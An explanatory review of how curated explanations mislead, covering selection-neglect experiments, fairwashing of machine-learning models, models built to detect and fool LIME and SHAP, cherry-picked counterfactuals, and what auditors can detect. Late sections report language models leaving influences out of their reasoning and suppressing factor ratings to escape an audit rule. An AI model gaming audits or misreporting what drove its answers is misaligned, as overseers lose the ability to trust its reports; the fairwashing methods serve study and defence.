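The sellers in these negotiations couldn't know what the buyer was leaving out. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) gave people a much easier problem at a laboratory in Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed and hid the rest, except that it always showed at least three more. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

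In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Someone who saw the first 150 and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, so the best guess for each is 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave an average answer of 109.8. The 74 people who had to remember on their own to account for the hidden numbers gave an average answer of 119.4, almost halfway from 110 to 130.

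Across all eight rounds, Enke scored each answer from 0 for full correction to 1 for complete selection neglect. The group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Few people consistently made partial corrections, even though the average was near the middle. Among 224 participants in three versions of the experiment, about a third reasoned more or less correctly and nearly a quarter ignored the hidden numbers completely. Most of the others answered inconsistently and leaned towards neglect.

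The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. When Enke asked participants for the likely average of ten numbers, all above 100 or all below it, nearly 80 per cent got it right. Another version hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for and participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. The answers followed much the same pattern, and many people still averaged only the numbers on the screen. They seem to have forgotten that the hidden numbers existed, which is a more basic error than misunderstanding how the computer had chosen what to show.

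People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to handle. In two further versions, every hidden number was a 70 whenever the participant had guessed "above". Some people saw four visible numbers such as 130, 130, 130 and 130, and others saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was about 0.25 to 0.3 points lower with the simple set, although working out what was missing took the same effort with both. An attacker might exploit this by surrounding an omission with true but demanding detail, but Enke tested only numbers, and nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive.

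Participants in Bonn had an advantage over most readers of an explanation, because they knew that the computer was hiding numbers and exactly how it chose which ones to hide. But the computer had nothing to gain, and a person with an obvious motive to hide bad news might arouse more suspicion.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a disclosure game like the ones Grossman and Milgrom analysed, with senders in place of sellers and receivers in place of buyers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, so the unravelling stopped partway.

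Jin and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs and observed their actions. The receivers' actions matched their stated beliefs, so carelessness or kindness can't easily explain their generosity. The senders' expectations of the receivers were accurate on average, and how much a sender withheld depended strongly on those expectations. So participants with no special training in deception could tell that omission, the only tactic the game tests, would work.

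### Emphasis and interpretation

Readers can have every relevant fact and still form the wrong impression. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles under headlines that stressed either the main point or a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year after a decade of decline. A headline about the rise was accurate but drew attention away from the longer decline.

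Misleading headlines impaired people's memory of factual articles such as this one and distorted the conclusions they drew from opinion pieces. The misleading headline on an opinion piece about genetically modified food warned of possible long-term health risks, a worry that the article raised but mostly answered. A warning about what "may" happen is harder to judge as true or false than a crime figure, so the burglary article is the clearer example of a true statement that misleads by emphasis. The experiment measured memory and inference, which is closer to measuring false belief than recording a purchase or a vote would be.

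Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, studied a stronger kind of guidance by testing Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of persuasion by interpretation. An investor and an adviser saw ten years of successes and failures by an invented company. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success had been constant before and after the change, though the two chances could differ. The adviser sent the investor an account that gave the year of the change and the chance of success under each chief executive. The investor, who wanted to be accurate, then estimated the company's current chance of success.

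Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was right. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had. In an example Barron and Fries give, the chief executive changed in year 6 and the chance of success fell from 66 to 50 per cent. An adviser who wanted a high estimate could claim that the change came in year 3 and that the chance had risen from 33 to 72 per cent. This credits the new chief executive with some of the old one's good years and makes the old one look worse so that the account still fits the record.

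That account is false, but the adviser was free to send it because only the company's record had to be true. The experiment therefore tests whether people who can see all the data will accept someone else's interpretation of it, rather than testing curated explanations. The investors did accept it. Those with a biased adviser ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser wanted them to be accurate, even in a version where the investor knew that the adviser had no extra information.

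Investors judged an account mainly by how well it fitted the record. When Barron and Fries made an account fit the record less well, fewer investors believed it. A claim about the company's prospects also persuaded more people when it came with a good explanation than with a bad one. Advisers anticipated this and adjusted the parts of the story that didn't affect their pay to make the whole more convincing. When investors had to choose between such an account and the true one, they picked the adviser's 49 per cent of the time.

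### What makes people harder to mislead

Asking a direct question helps against omission. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which the seller of a computer knew that its hard drive was faulty. No buyer found out about the fault without asking. Asking made buyers much more likely to hear the truth, although some sellers lied.

Questions are a weaker defence against paltering. The landowners in Study 2 asked the right question, and those who received a palter in reply were almost as misled as those who received a lie. A landowner who noticed that the buyer hadn't answered could perhaps have asked again, but the researchers didn't test whether coaching people to notice this would help. Asking does make a palter harder to excuse. In Study 5, people who imagined paltering about a car's engine rated their own ethics at 2.7 out of 7 if the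 buyer had asked about the engine, and 3.4 if the buyer had asked only about dents.

Reminding participants that something was missing had a large effect in Bonn. Enke repeated the main experiment with a hint, shown in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers that the computer was hiding. The median score for neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. The hint worked well because participants already had everything they needed to fill the gap, which few readers have. The same hint might prompt the applicant with the lender's letter to ask a question, but the applicant would still have no way to guess that the lender had a rule about postcodes.

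Feedback gave mixed results. Enke had 75 people complete six practice tasks, told them the correct answers and what their own would have earned, and then gave them the eight standard tasks. They showed as much neglect as people who had received no feedback. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that receivers trusted silent senders too much specifically when the receivers lacked repeated feedback. The lesson was probably simpler in their game, where silence is always a bad sign. In Enke's task, the hidden numbers pulled the estimate up in some rounds and down in others, so a participant who learned that an answer was 15 too high couldn't easily tell why. If people get any feedback on explanations, their situation is usually closer to that of Enke's participants, and the feedback can be slow, as it was for the lender's applicant, who waited a year for one result.

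Seeing the answers of others with the same evidence didn't help much either. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing those of two other people who had done the same task, but they mostly kept their original ones.

Competition had a more useful effect, at least on senders. When Barron and Fries's advisers faced a rival account that fitted the record well, they sent accounts that fitted it better and exaggerated less, because a closer fit left less room for a biased claim. The benefit depends on the quality of the rival account, and an applicant reading a lender's letter usually has no rival account.

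Knowing what the sender stands to gain seemed to help in the car-accident experiment that Miller describes, but it didn't protect the sellers in Study 2, who almost certainly realised that a buyer wants to pay less. Knowing that someone has a motive doesn't reveal which fact they have left out. Disclosing the motive might help more when readers see all the facts and only the motive is hidden.

Barron and Fries tried three changes to their set-up that might have protected investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth. *Narrative Persuasion 3*, a plan lodged with the American Economic Association's register of experiments (the AEA RCT Registry), adds a treatment in which investors learn the adviser's incentives in every round. Under the plan, investors also state their beliefs before they meet the adviser, so the researchers can measure how much each account changes those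 beliefs.

Another experiment on the AEA RCT Registry, *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026), began at the University of California, San Diego in April 2026 and runs until the end of December. It examines the combined effect of a sender's private information and the sender's interpretation. A company explaining its own decision model has both advantages, since it knows how the model works and chooses the explanation that outsiders receive.

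## How a biased model is made to look fair

A company that has to explain its own black-box model can generate thousands of candidate explanations and compare them before anyone outside sees one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of fairwashing and a program that does it. In the paper's scenario, a group of people complain that a model treated them unfairly, and the company replies with a surrogate model that imitates the original. Many surrogates do this about equally well, but some look much fairer, so the company can show the complainants the fairest-looking one.

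### Searching for a fair-looking imitation

The surrogates were rule lists. A reader goes down the list of if-then rules until one applies, and uses a default answer if none does.

Aïvodji and colleagues measured fairness by *demographic parity*, which holds when a model gives a particular prediction to the same share of each group. They defined unfairness as the gap between these shares. If a model predicts a high income for 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, its unfairness is 0.13. The measure does not depend on whether the predictions are correct.

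Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low score on this formula:

score = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Error is the share of cases in which the list disagrees with the black-box model, so it equals one minus fidelity. Length is the number of rules, and λ is a small penalty per rule that keeps the list readable. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much unfairness counts compared with error. For example, suppose two lists have four rules each and λ is 0.005:

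| | Error | Unfairness | Score if β = 0.1 | Score if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful list | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.078 | 0.110 |
| Fairer-looking list | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the fairer-looking list the winner, although it is the worse imitation.

After finding the best list, LaundryML bans one of the conditions in it, finds the best list without that condition, and repeats this to build a large collection. Aïvodji and colleagues ran the search with 12 combinations of β and λ on each of two public datasets, collecting 50 lists each time. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the black-box model and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

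The black-box models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years.

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Sex | Race |
| Unfairness of the black-box model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
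| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Protected attribute's rank in the black-box model | 2nd | 5th |
| Its rank in the chosen rule list | Last | 13th |

The ranks come from FairML, an auditing program that orders features by their influence on a model's predictions. If someone ran FairML on the rule list instead of the model, sex would seem to matter less than any other feature.

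The income result is much stronger than the recidivism result. The recidivism rules disagree with the model on one in four offenders, so a complainant who knew this would have good reason to reject the rules.

Even a fidelity of 90.8 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If a model predicts a high income for 20 people in 100, a rule that predicts a low income for everyone will match it 80 per cent of the time and have an unfairness of zero. A surrogate with high fidelity can also hide a bias, because fidelity is measured across everyone and the bias may affect only a few people. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, a surrogate that predicted a high income for seven more women than the model did would cut the unfairness from 0.13 to 0.06 while agreeing with the model on 193 of 200 people, or 96.5 per cent.

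A second version of LaundryML explains one decision at a time. It takes a person the model rejected, finds the tenth of the complainants most similar to them, and looks for rules that reject this person but treat the groups among those neighbours equally. Aïvodji and colleagues tried it on 2,634 women in the income data and 285 black offenders in the recidivism data. With β at 0.9, they found rules with zero unfairness for every woman and rules at most half as unfair as the model for every offender.

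Finding fair-looking rules to explain a biased model's decision is easier than it looks, because the rules have to match the model on only that decision. If the model rejected someone, a rule that rejects the whole neighbourhood would always qualify, since it gives that person the same answer as the model and treats everyone else the same way. The person would have to know how the model treated the neighbours to see what was wrong with the rule.

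Aïvodji and colleagues trained the biased models themselves and invented the company. Their experiments, like the later ones on public datasets, show that fairwashing is feasible, but they are not evidence that any company has done it.

### New people and other models

An explanation tailored to one group of complainants might fail for the next group, or after the company updates its model. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested both possibilities on four datasets, with four kinds of black-box model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness. They first confirmed that fairwashing worked in this wider range of cases. Logistic regressions, a simple kind of surrogate, exceeded the fidelity shown in the last column below while being at most half as unfair as the black-box model.

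| Dataset | Groups compared | Demographic parity gap of the black-box models | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women and men | 0.16 to 0.17 | Over 92% |
| Bank Marketing | Ages 30 to 60 and all others | 0.09 to 0.10 | Over 96% |
| COMPAS (Florida offenders) | Black and white people | 0.24 to 0.28 | Over 81% |
| Default Credit | Women and men | 0.02 to 0.03 | Over 90% |

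The credit result is weak evidence, because there was almost no gap to hide in those models. Fidelity was lowest on COMPAS, where the gap was widest.

The surrogates then did about as well on people whose data had not been used to build them, with a considerable drop in fidelity in only a minority of cases. Many also worked for models other than the ones they were built to explain. One surrogate, built to explain a neural network trained on the income data, matched that network 95 per cent of the time and three other kinds of model 93 to 95 per cent of the time. In some other combinations, the surrogate no longer met the fairness limit when Aïvodji and colleagues compared it with a different model.

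Models trained on the same data tend to agree, so it makes sense that a good imitation of one is often a good imitation of another. A company's true claim about fidelity may therefore hold for later complainants and later versions of the model without a new search.

Fairwashing is easier when high-fidelity surrogates differ widely in fairness. If all of them are about as unfair as the model, none can make it look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range of fairness for Adult Income than for COMPAS, which fits the lower fidelity of the fair-looking surrogates for COMPAS.

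### Misleading with perfect fidelity

One might hope that requiring a fidelity of 100 per cent would solve the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can reach that level and still mislead. The proof needs only two features:

1. Each applicant has a permitted feature and a prohibited one. Both are numbers that can fall on either side of zero, and for every applicant the two are equal.
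2. The black-box model accepts an applicant if the prohibited feature is zero or more.
3. The explanation is a rule that accepts an applicant if the permitted feature is zero or more.
4. Since the features are equal, the model and the rule accept exactly the same people, so fidelity is 100 per cent.
5. A reader who objects to any use of the prohibited feature would reject the model after seeing how it works, but would accept it after seeing the explanation.

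The first four steps are mathematics, but the fifth is an assumption about readers. This is why Lakkaraju and Bastani call such explanations "potentially misleading", although their own study of law students supports the assumption.

In a town where everyone north of the river belongs to one ethnic group and everyone south of it to another, a lender that refuses applicants because of their ethnicity could offer a rule based on which side of the river they live on. That rule would match all of the lender's decisions.

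The rule about the river hides the lender's use of ethnicity, whereas LaundryML hides the gap in outcomes. A surrogate that matches the model's decision for everybody accepts the same share of each group as the model does, so the two have the same demographic parity gap. Anyone who counted the refusals under the river rule would therefore find them all in one ethnic group. LaundryML can hide the gap only by giving some people a different decision from the model's. Its fairer appearance comes entirely from the 9 per cent of income predictions that its rules get wrong.

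Perfect correlation is rare, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general theorem. It concerns a model that readers would reject if they saw its workings, and it adds up three quantities:

- the disagreement between the model and its best possible explanation, with no features banned;
- twice the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that readers would find acceptable;
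- the extra disagreement that results from explaining that substitute using only acceptable rules.

A misleading explanation exists if the total is no more than the disagreement readers will tolerate. For instance, if the three disagreements are 2, 1 and 1 per cent, the total is 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 = 5 per cent, so readers who accept 95 per cent fidelity can be misled. The substitute's disagreement counts twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back. This disagreement is small when the permitted features include good proxies for the prohibited ones.

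Lakkaraju and Bastani also built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. An explanation allowed to mention both had a fidelity of 98.9 per cent, and one that could mention neither had a fidelity of 98.2 per cent. Leaving out race and gender, the two features that most needed disclosing, lowered fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points.

Similar problems arise when researchers study an open language model to explain a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that two language models can make matching predictions while giving different weight to parts of the input.

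### Which of the statements are true

As with the lender's rule about savings, whether fairwashing uses correct information depends on the wording. The company in the Adult Income example could write any of these:

| Statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "These rules match 91% of our model's decisions about you as a group." | Yes |
| "Under these rules, the gap between men and women is about 6 points." | Yes, but it suggests that the model's gap is similar |
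| "Our model uses these rules." | No |
| "Under our model, the gap between men and women is about 6 points." | No, it is 13 points |

A company that made only the first two statements would be giving a curated explanation in the strict sense. It would leave out the model's own gap and the fact that the company had searched hundreds of rule lists for one with a smaller gap. Either of the other statements would be false.

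The law sometimes requires an explanation of how the model really reached its decision. An American lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official interpretation requires those reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Reasons taken from a surrogate that only reproduces the model's decisions wouldn't satisfy this. A lender using a credit scoring system also can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so the lender's letter described earlier, which left out the postcode, would break this rule.

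*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that no explanation fitted to a finished model from outside can certify that the model's decision process is fair. The two-feature proof shows why past decisions aren't enough, since the same decisions could come from a rule about either feature.

### Models that behave differently under examination

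An outsider who can send inputs to the model can also invent an applicant whose two features differ. Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, use this idea. LIME makes random changes to a person's data, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula that gives each feature a weight. SHAP replaces some features with typical values and divides the credit for the prediction among all the features.

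The invented people that LIME and SHAP use to test a model often look odd, and a model can learn to recognise them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this to build models that treat real and invented people differently. A detector first judges whether the data describe a real person. If they do, the model decides by race alone (or gender alone, in a German credit dataset). Otherwise it decides by an innocuous feature.

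In one example from the COMPAS data, LIME correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature zero. After the attack, it gave race zero and a meaningless feature 0.42. The attack put a meaningless feature in place of the protected attribute at the top of LIME's ranking in 100 per cent of the COMPAS cases and 91 per cent of the German ones. The same attack worked less often against SHAP, succeeding in 84 per cent of COMPAS cases. A version that used two meaningless features displaced race from first place in only 67 per cent.

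The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real people as the original biased models, but those built to fool SHAP did so only 75 to 91 per cent of the time.

The explanation in this attack is false because it implies that race has no influence on decisions about real people, when race is the only influence on them. A company could accurately report that LIME gave race a weight of zero, but it would have built the model to produce that result. LaundryML leaves the model unchanged and uses only the model's real decisions.

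Researchers have since proposed defences. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents an explanation method as invulnerable to the attack and tests it by rerunning the experiments of Slack and colleagues. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a measure of explanation quality that detects the attack. A company can also mislead an auditor without changing the model or the explanation, by providing a hand-picked sample of decisions that looks fair (*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, 2025).

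### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A company may not need special software to make a biased model look fair. Ordinary explanation methods often give different answers about the same decision, so the company could pick the most favourable one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed ran into such disagreements in their daily work. In 86 per cent of responses to an accompanying online study, practitioners either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as using their favourite method, or did not know how to settle it. If honest analysts choose arbitrarily, it will be hard to show that a company chose an explanation to hide bias.

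Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision, offer even more choice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed them for automated decisions, noted that one decision can have several such explanations and suggested that providing a varied set may help. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compared ten algorithms on one credit applicant and found that their explanations varied widely. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that such explanations give decision makers "unchecked power" over which features to highlight.

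*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional loan applicant, Alice, whom a lender's model has rejected. The lender, Bob, tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. He doesn't mention that being a man would also have been enough. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds.

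The explanation was true, and it gave Alice a plan that worked, which the earlier lender's letter did not do for its applicant. It misled her only about whether the model was fair, and she was less likely to question that because the plan had worked.

Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so anyone who saw both could catch him breaking his own rule. Hinns and colleagues show how he could avoid this with another applicant, a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. These are three of her valid explanations:

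| She would have got the loan if she had… | Features changed | Distance from her real data |
|---|---|---|
| earned €28,000 and been a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| earned €30,000, had a permanent job and been 35 | 3 | 1.500 |

The first explanation has the fewest changes, but the second is slightly closer to her real data on a standard measure of distance. Bob can look at all the candidates, pick the second, and then say that he always gives the closest explanation. That is true in this case, but he leaves out that he chose the measure after seeing which explanation was closest by that measure.

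Explanations that avoid sensitive features aren't necessarily more complicated. Hinns and colleagues ran a common counterfactual method on the Adult Income data, both with sensitive features free to change and with them held fixed. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs with fixed sensitive features needed fewer changes on average. The method returns the first answer it finds, so the result depends heavily on chance.

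The selection can also happen earlier, in the choice of model. *X Hacking* (2024) shows how to search through models of acceptable accuracy for one whose SHAP scores support a conclusion chosen in advance. The scores accurately describe the chosen model, so they don't misrepresent a lender's decisions if the lender actually uses that model. But they mislead anyone who takes them as evidence of what predicts repayment in general, because the scores of another equally good model could have supported a different conclusion.

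Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, apply the same idea to individual decisions. A company can train many reasonable models and keep one that rejects a particular person. It can then publish its code and data, and anyone who runs the code will get the same model and the same rejection. Everything the company discloses is genuine, but it leaves out the models that would have accepted that person. Chou and colleagues also edited the numbers inside trained models, which was more powerful but leaves traces in the code. In four datasets, they could reverse the decision about any one person, with a single exception, while keeping the model's overall prediction error within 1 per cent of the original.

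### Explanations written by language models

Many researchers now propose using a language model to turn scores such as SHAP's into prose for the applicant. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluent writing can make an unfounded reason for a credit decision more persuasive than the correct one. It says the usual precautions include giving the language model only a few top-ranked factors and forbidding it to invent numbers.

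These precautions guard against false statements but not omissions. If a model's bias works through a dozen weak proxies for ethnicity, none of them may rank among the top few inputs. Ethnicity can't appear if the lender left it out of the model's inputs, because SHAP only scores inputs. The resulting letter could be entirely accurate without revealing the bias, even if nobody at the lender intended to hide it.

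The writing stage can add its own bias. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests for this by having language models write about the same case with the person's protected attribute disclosed, withheld or swapped for another. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences between groups in how accurately the text reported the scores. Withholding the attribute removed most of the other differences, but neither step was enough alone. A text that passed every such test would still only be faithful to the scores, so it would leave out anything about the lender's model that the scores missed.

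Sometimes a language model both makes the decision and explains it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences that models leave out of their written reasoning, and found that five of seven models favoured female candidates in hiring decisions without mentioning it. The effects were small, at about 3 to 5 per cent. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, so there was no obvious attacker behind the omission.

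A badly designed check can encourage a model to understate what influenced its answer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that must rate how much each factor influenced its answer. An auditor changes some of the factors to see whether the answer changes, and penalises the model if its ratings don't match the results. If the auditor tests only the factors the model rates highest, the model can escape testing by rating every factor at zero.

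Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time, and the auditor picks one that the model reports and tests it three times. An honest rating of 0.5 can't match the measured rate, which must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the honest model loses about 0.08 points on average. A model that rates both factors zero loses nothing, because it reports no factor to test. If the auditor picks from both factors at random, the honest model still loses 0.08, but the silent one loses 0.33. When Zhang and colleagues explained the scoring to five commercial language models, the models switched almost every time between suppressing factors and reporting them truthfully, depending on the auditor's rule. Rating a factor zero when it changed the answer is a false statement, so this suppression goes beyond selecting among true statements.

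## What an auditor can and cannot detect

An auditor can catch a misleading explanation only by comparing it with a reference. A complex model may not have a correct explanation to use as that reference.

### No single correct explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations that serve a shared goal from explanations between opponents. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most informative explanation available, while a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue wants one that nobody can contest.

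Some researchers argue that there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility for a complex model's decision among its inputs. This is why explanation methods disagree, and even a single method leaves some choice to a bank explaining its decision about an applicant. SHAP, for example, compares the applicant with a reference group that the bank selects. If everyone in that group is a woman, replacing a female applicant's sex with theirs changes nothing, so SHAP gives sex a score of zero. If the group includes men, the score may be large, and each score is correct for its reference group.

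Bordt and colleagues found that the bank can also change its explanations by choosing a different model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. In the case Bordt and colleagues tested, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

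An auditor can still challenge some explanations. The lender in the earlier example refused people on income or postcode, and that rule can be fully explained in one sentence. Even with a complex model, an auditor who can send it invented applicants can check whether an extra €3,000 of income would have changed the decision. But if it would have, the auditor has no standard for saying that the bank should have given one of the other hundred explanations instead.

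Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor with this kind of access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. An auditor who also has the source code and training data can find out whether the company tampered with the explanation method, but not which of the reasonable settings were right. A record of the explanations the company considered and rejected would be better evidence that it picked one to mislead, but neither auditor has that record.

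### One applicant with one explanation

Most people who receive an explanation can't test the model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who excludes people because of their skin colour will give another reason, such as white shoes. The person can see that their shoes are white, but not whether the club lets in other people with white shoes.

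Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect this kind of deception from a single explanation. The customer can check only that the explanation fits their own data and the decision they received. A company can make the decision with a discriminatory model, then explain it with an invented rule that uses only permitted features. The invented rule has to match the real decision for only that customer, so one always exists. Half of all possible rules match it, because every rule that accepts the customer has an opposite that refuses them.

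An auditor who can see more than one decision can detect the use of a prohibited feature by finding two people who are identical in every permitted respect but get different decisions. Such a pair exists among the possible inputs if and only if the model directly uses a prohibited feature. In the worst case, though, the auditor would have to try every possible input to find it.

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard the search is in practice by training 30 neural networks on the German credit data and swapping prohibited features between real profiles.

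| Feature swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs to test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 160 |

(A direct calculation from the average rates gives lower numbers, such as 107 pairs for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status.)

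A loan applicant cannot make this many queries, but a regulator with automated access easily can, unless the company limits the number of queries. The test also detects only direct use of a prohibited feature. If a model discriminates through postcodes and the auditor counts postcode as a permitted feature, the test will miss it.

The bouncer's explanation is false, since white shoes had nothing to do with the decision. Every sentence in the lender's letter was true, but a similar comparison would show that what the letter implied was false. If two people each earn 34,000 and the lender accepts one and refuses the other, income can't be the only requirement. The comparison wouldn't identify the postcode rule, and the lender could still point out that it never claimed to list every requirement.

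### Checking a surrogate model

Some auditors receive a surrogate model instead of individual explanations. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) considers an auditor who knows the decisions a group of complainants received and can query the company's surrogate, but has no access to the original model.

Honest surrogates can show a smaller gap between groups than the real decisions do, so a smaller gap alone doesn't prove fairwashing. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A surrogate built in good faith accepts 90 per cent of the people the model accepted and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those it refused. It accepts 50 men and 34 women, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, some shrinkage is unavoidable when an imperfect surrogate makes each kind of error at the same rate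 for both groups. They count this accidental shrinkage as fairwashing when they call fairwashing impossible to eliminate.

Deliberate fairwashing leaves a different pattern of errors. In this example, the company could offer another surrogate that accepts 40 men and 40 women:

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of the 50 men the model accepted | 45 | 40 |
| Accepts, of the 50 men the model refused | 5 | 0 |
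| Accepts, of the 30 women the model accepted | 27 | 30 |
| Accepts, of the 70 women the model refused | 7 | 10 |
| Gap between men and women | 16 points | 0 points |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |

An auditor can't tell the two surrogates apart by their fidelity, even by calculating it separately for men and women. But the fairwashed surrogate's errors about men are all wrongful refusals, and its errors about women are all wrongful acceptances. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that measures how much the error rates differ between groups and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

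A company that knows about the detector can look for a surrogate that stays under the threshold. In one test on the COMPAS data, the original model had a gap of 0.214. The company could still present a surrogate with no gap when the threshold was 0.2, but when it was 0.1, the smallest gap the company could show was 0.107, half the original. An auditor can't keep lowering the threshold, because honest surrogates also have somewhat uneven errors and would start to be flagged.

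The detector works by measuring a surrogate's errors, so it cannot flag a surrogate that matches every decision. It would miss the rule about which side of the river applicants live on, which hid a lender's use of ethnicity. Aïvodji and colleagues give another reason to expect detection to be difficult: a fairwashed surrogate can keep working for new people and other models.

### Genuine records in a selected sample

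A company can also show an auditor real decisions but choose which ones. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers a company that publishes a dataset as evidence of its fairness. The paper's method gives each genuine record a probability of selection, so that the sample looks fair but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original data. The paper reports that this biased sampling is hard to detect in theory and in experiments. On the Adult Income data, it reduced the apparent gap between groups from 0.18 to 0.07. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* reproduced this result by rerunning the 2019 paper's code.

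This is a curated explanation in the strict sense. Every record is real and the auditor's arithmetic is correct, so the only falsehood is the impression that the sample is typical. If the company said outright that the sample was typical, it would be making a false statement.

The size of the sample matters a great deal. Suppose a company has records on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and its model accepted half of the men and 30 per cent of the women. The auditor uses the *disparate impact ratio*, which is the lower group's acceptance rate divided by the higher group's. Here it is 0.6, and a common standard requires at least 0.8. The company picks a sample that just reaches 0.8:

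| | All records | Sample of 200 | Sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 2,500 of 5,000 | 45 of 100 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Women accepted | 1,500 of 5,000 | 36 of 100 | 360 of 1,000 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Random samples at least this unusual | – | About 1 in 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million |

Someone with access to all the records could be almost certain that the larger sample wasn't random, but would have no reason to suspect the smaller one. An auditor who sees only the sample can't compare it with the full records, whatever the sample's size.

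*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* tests this on seven datasets. A supervisory authority has the complete data and applies seven statistical tests of whether the sample could be a random draw. The samples contain 10 or 20 per cent of the records, which means 500 or 1,000 people for Adult Income and 2,000 or 4,000 for the others. Some manipulation methods alter people's records, while others only change how often genuine records appear. The table gives the best ratio that entropic methods, one family that uses only genuine records, achieved without failing any of the seven tests.

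| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
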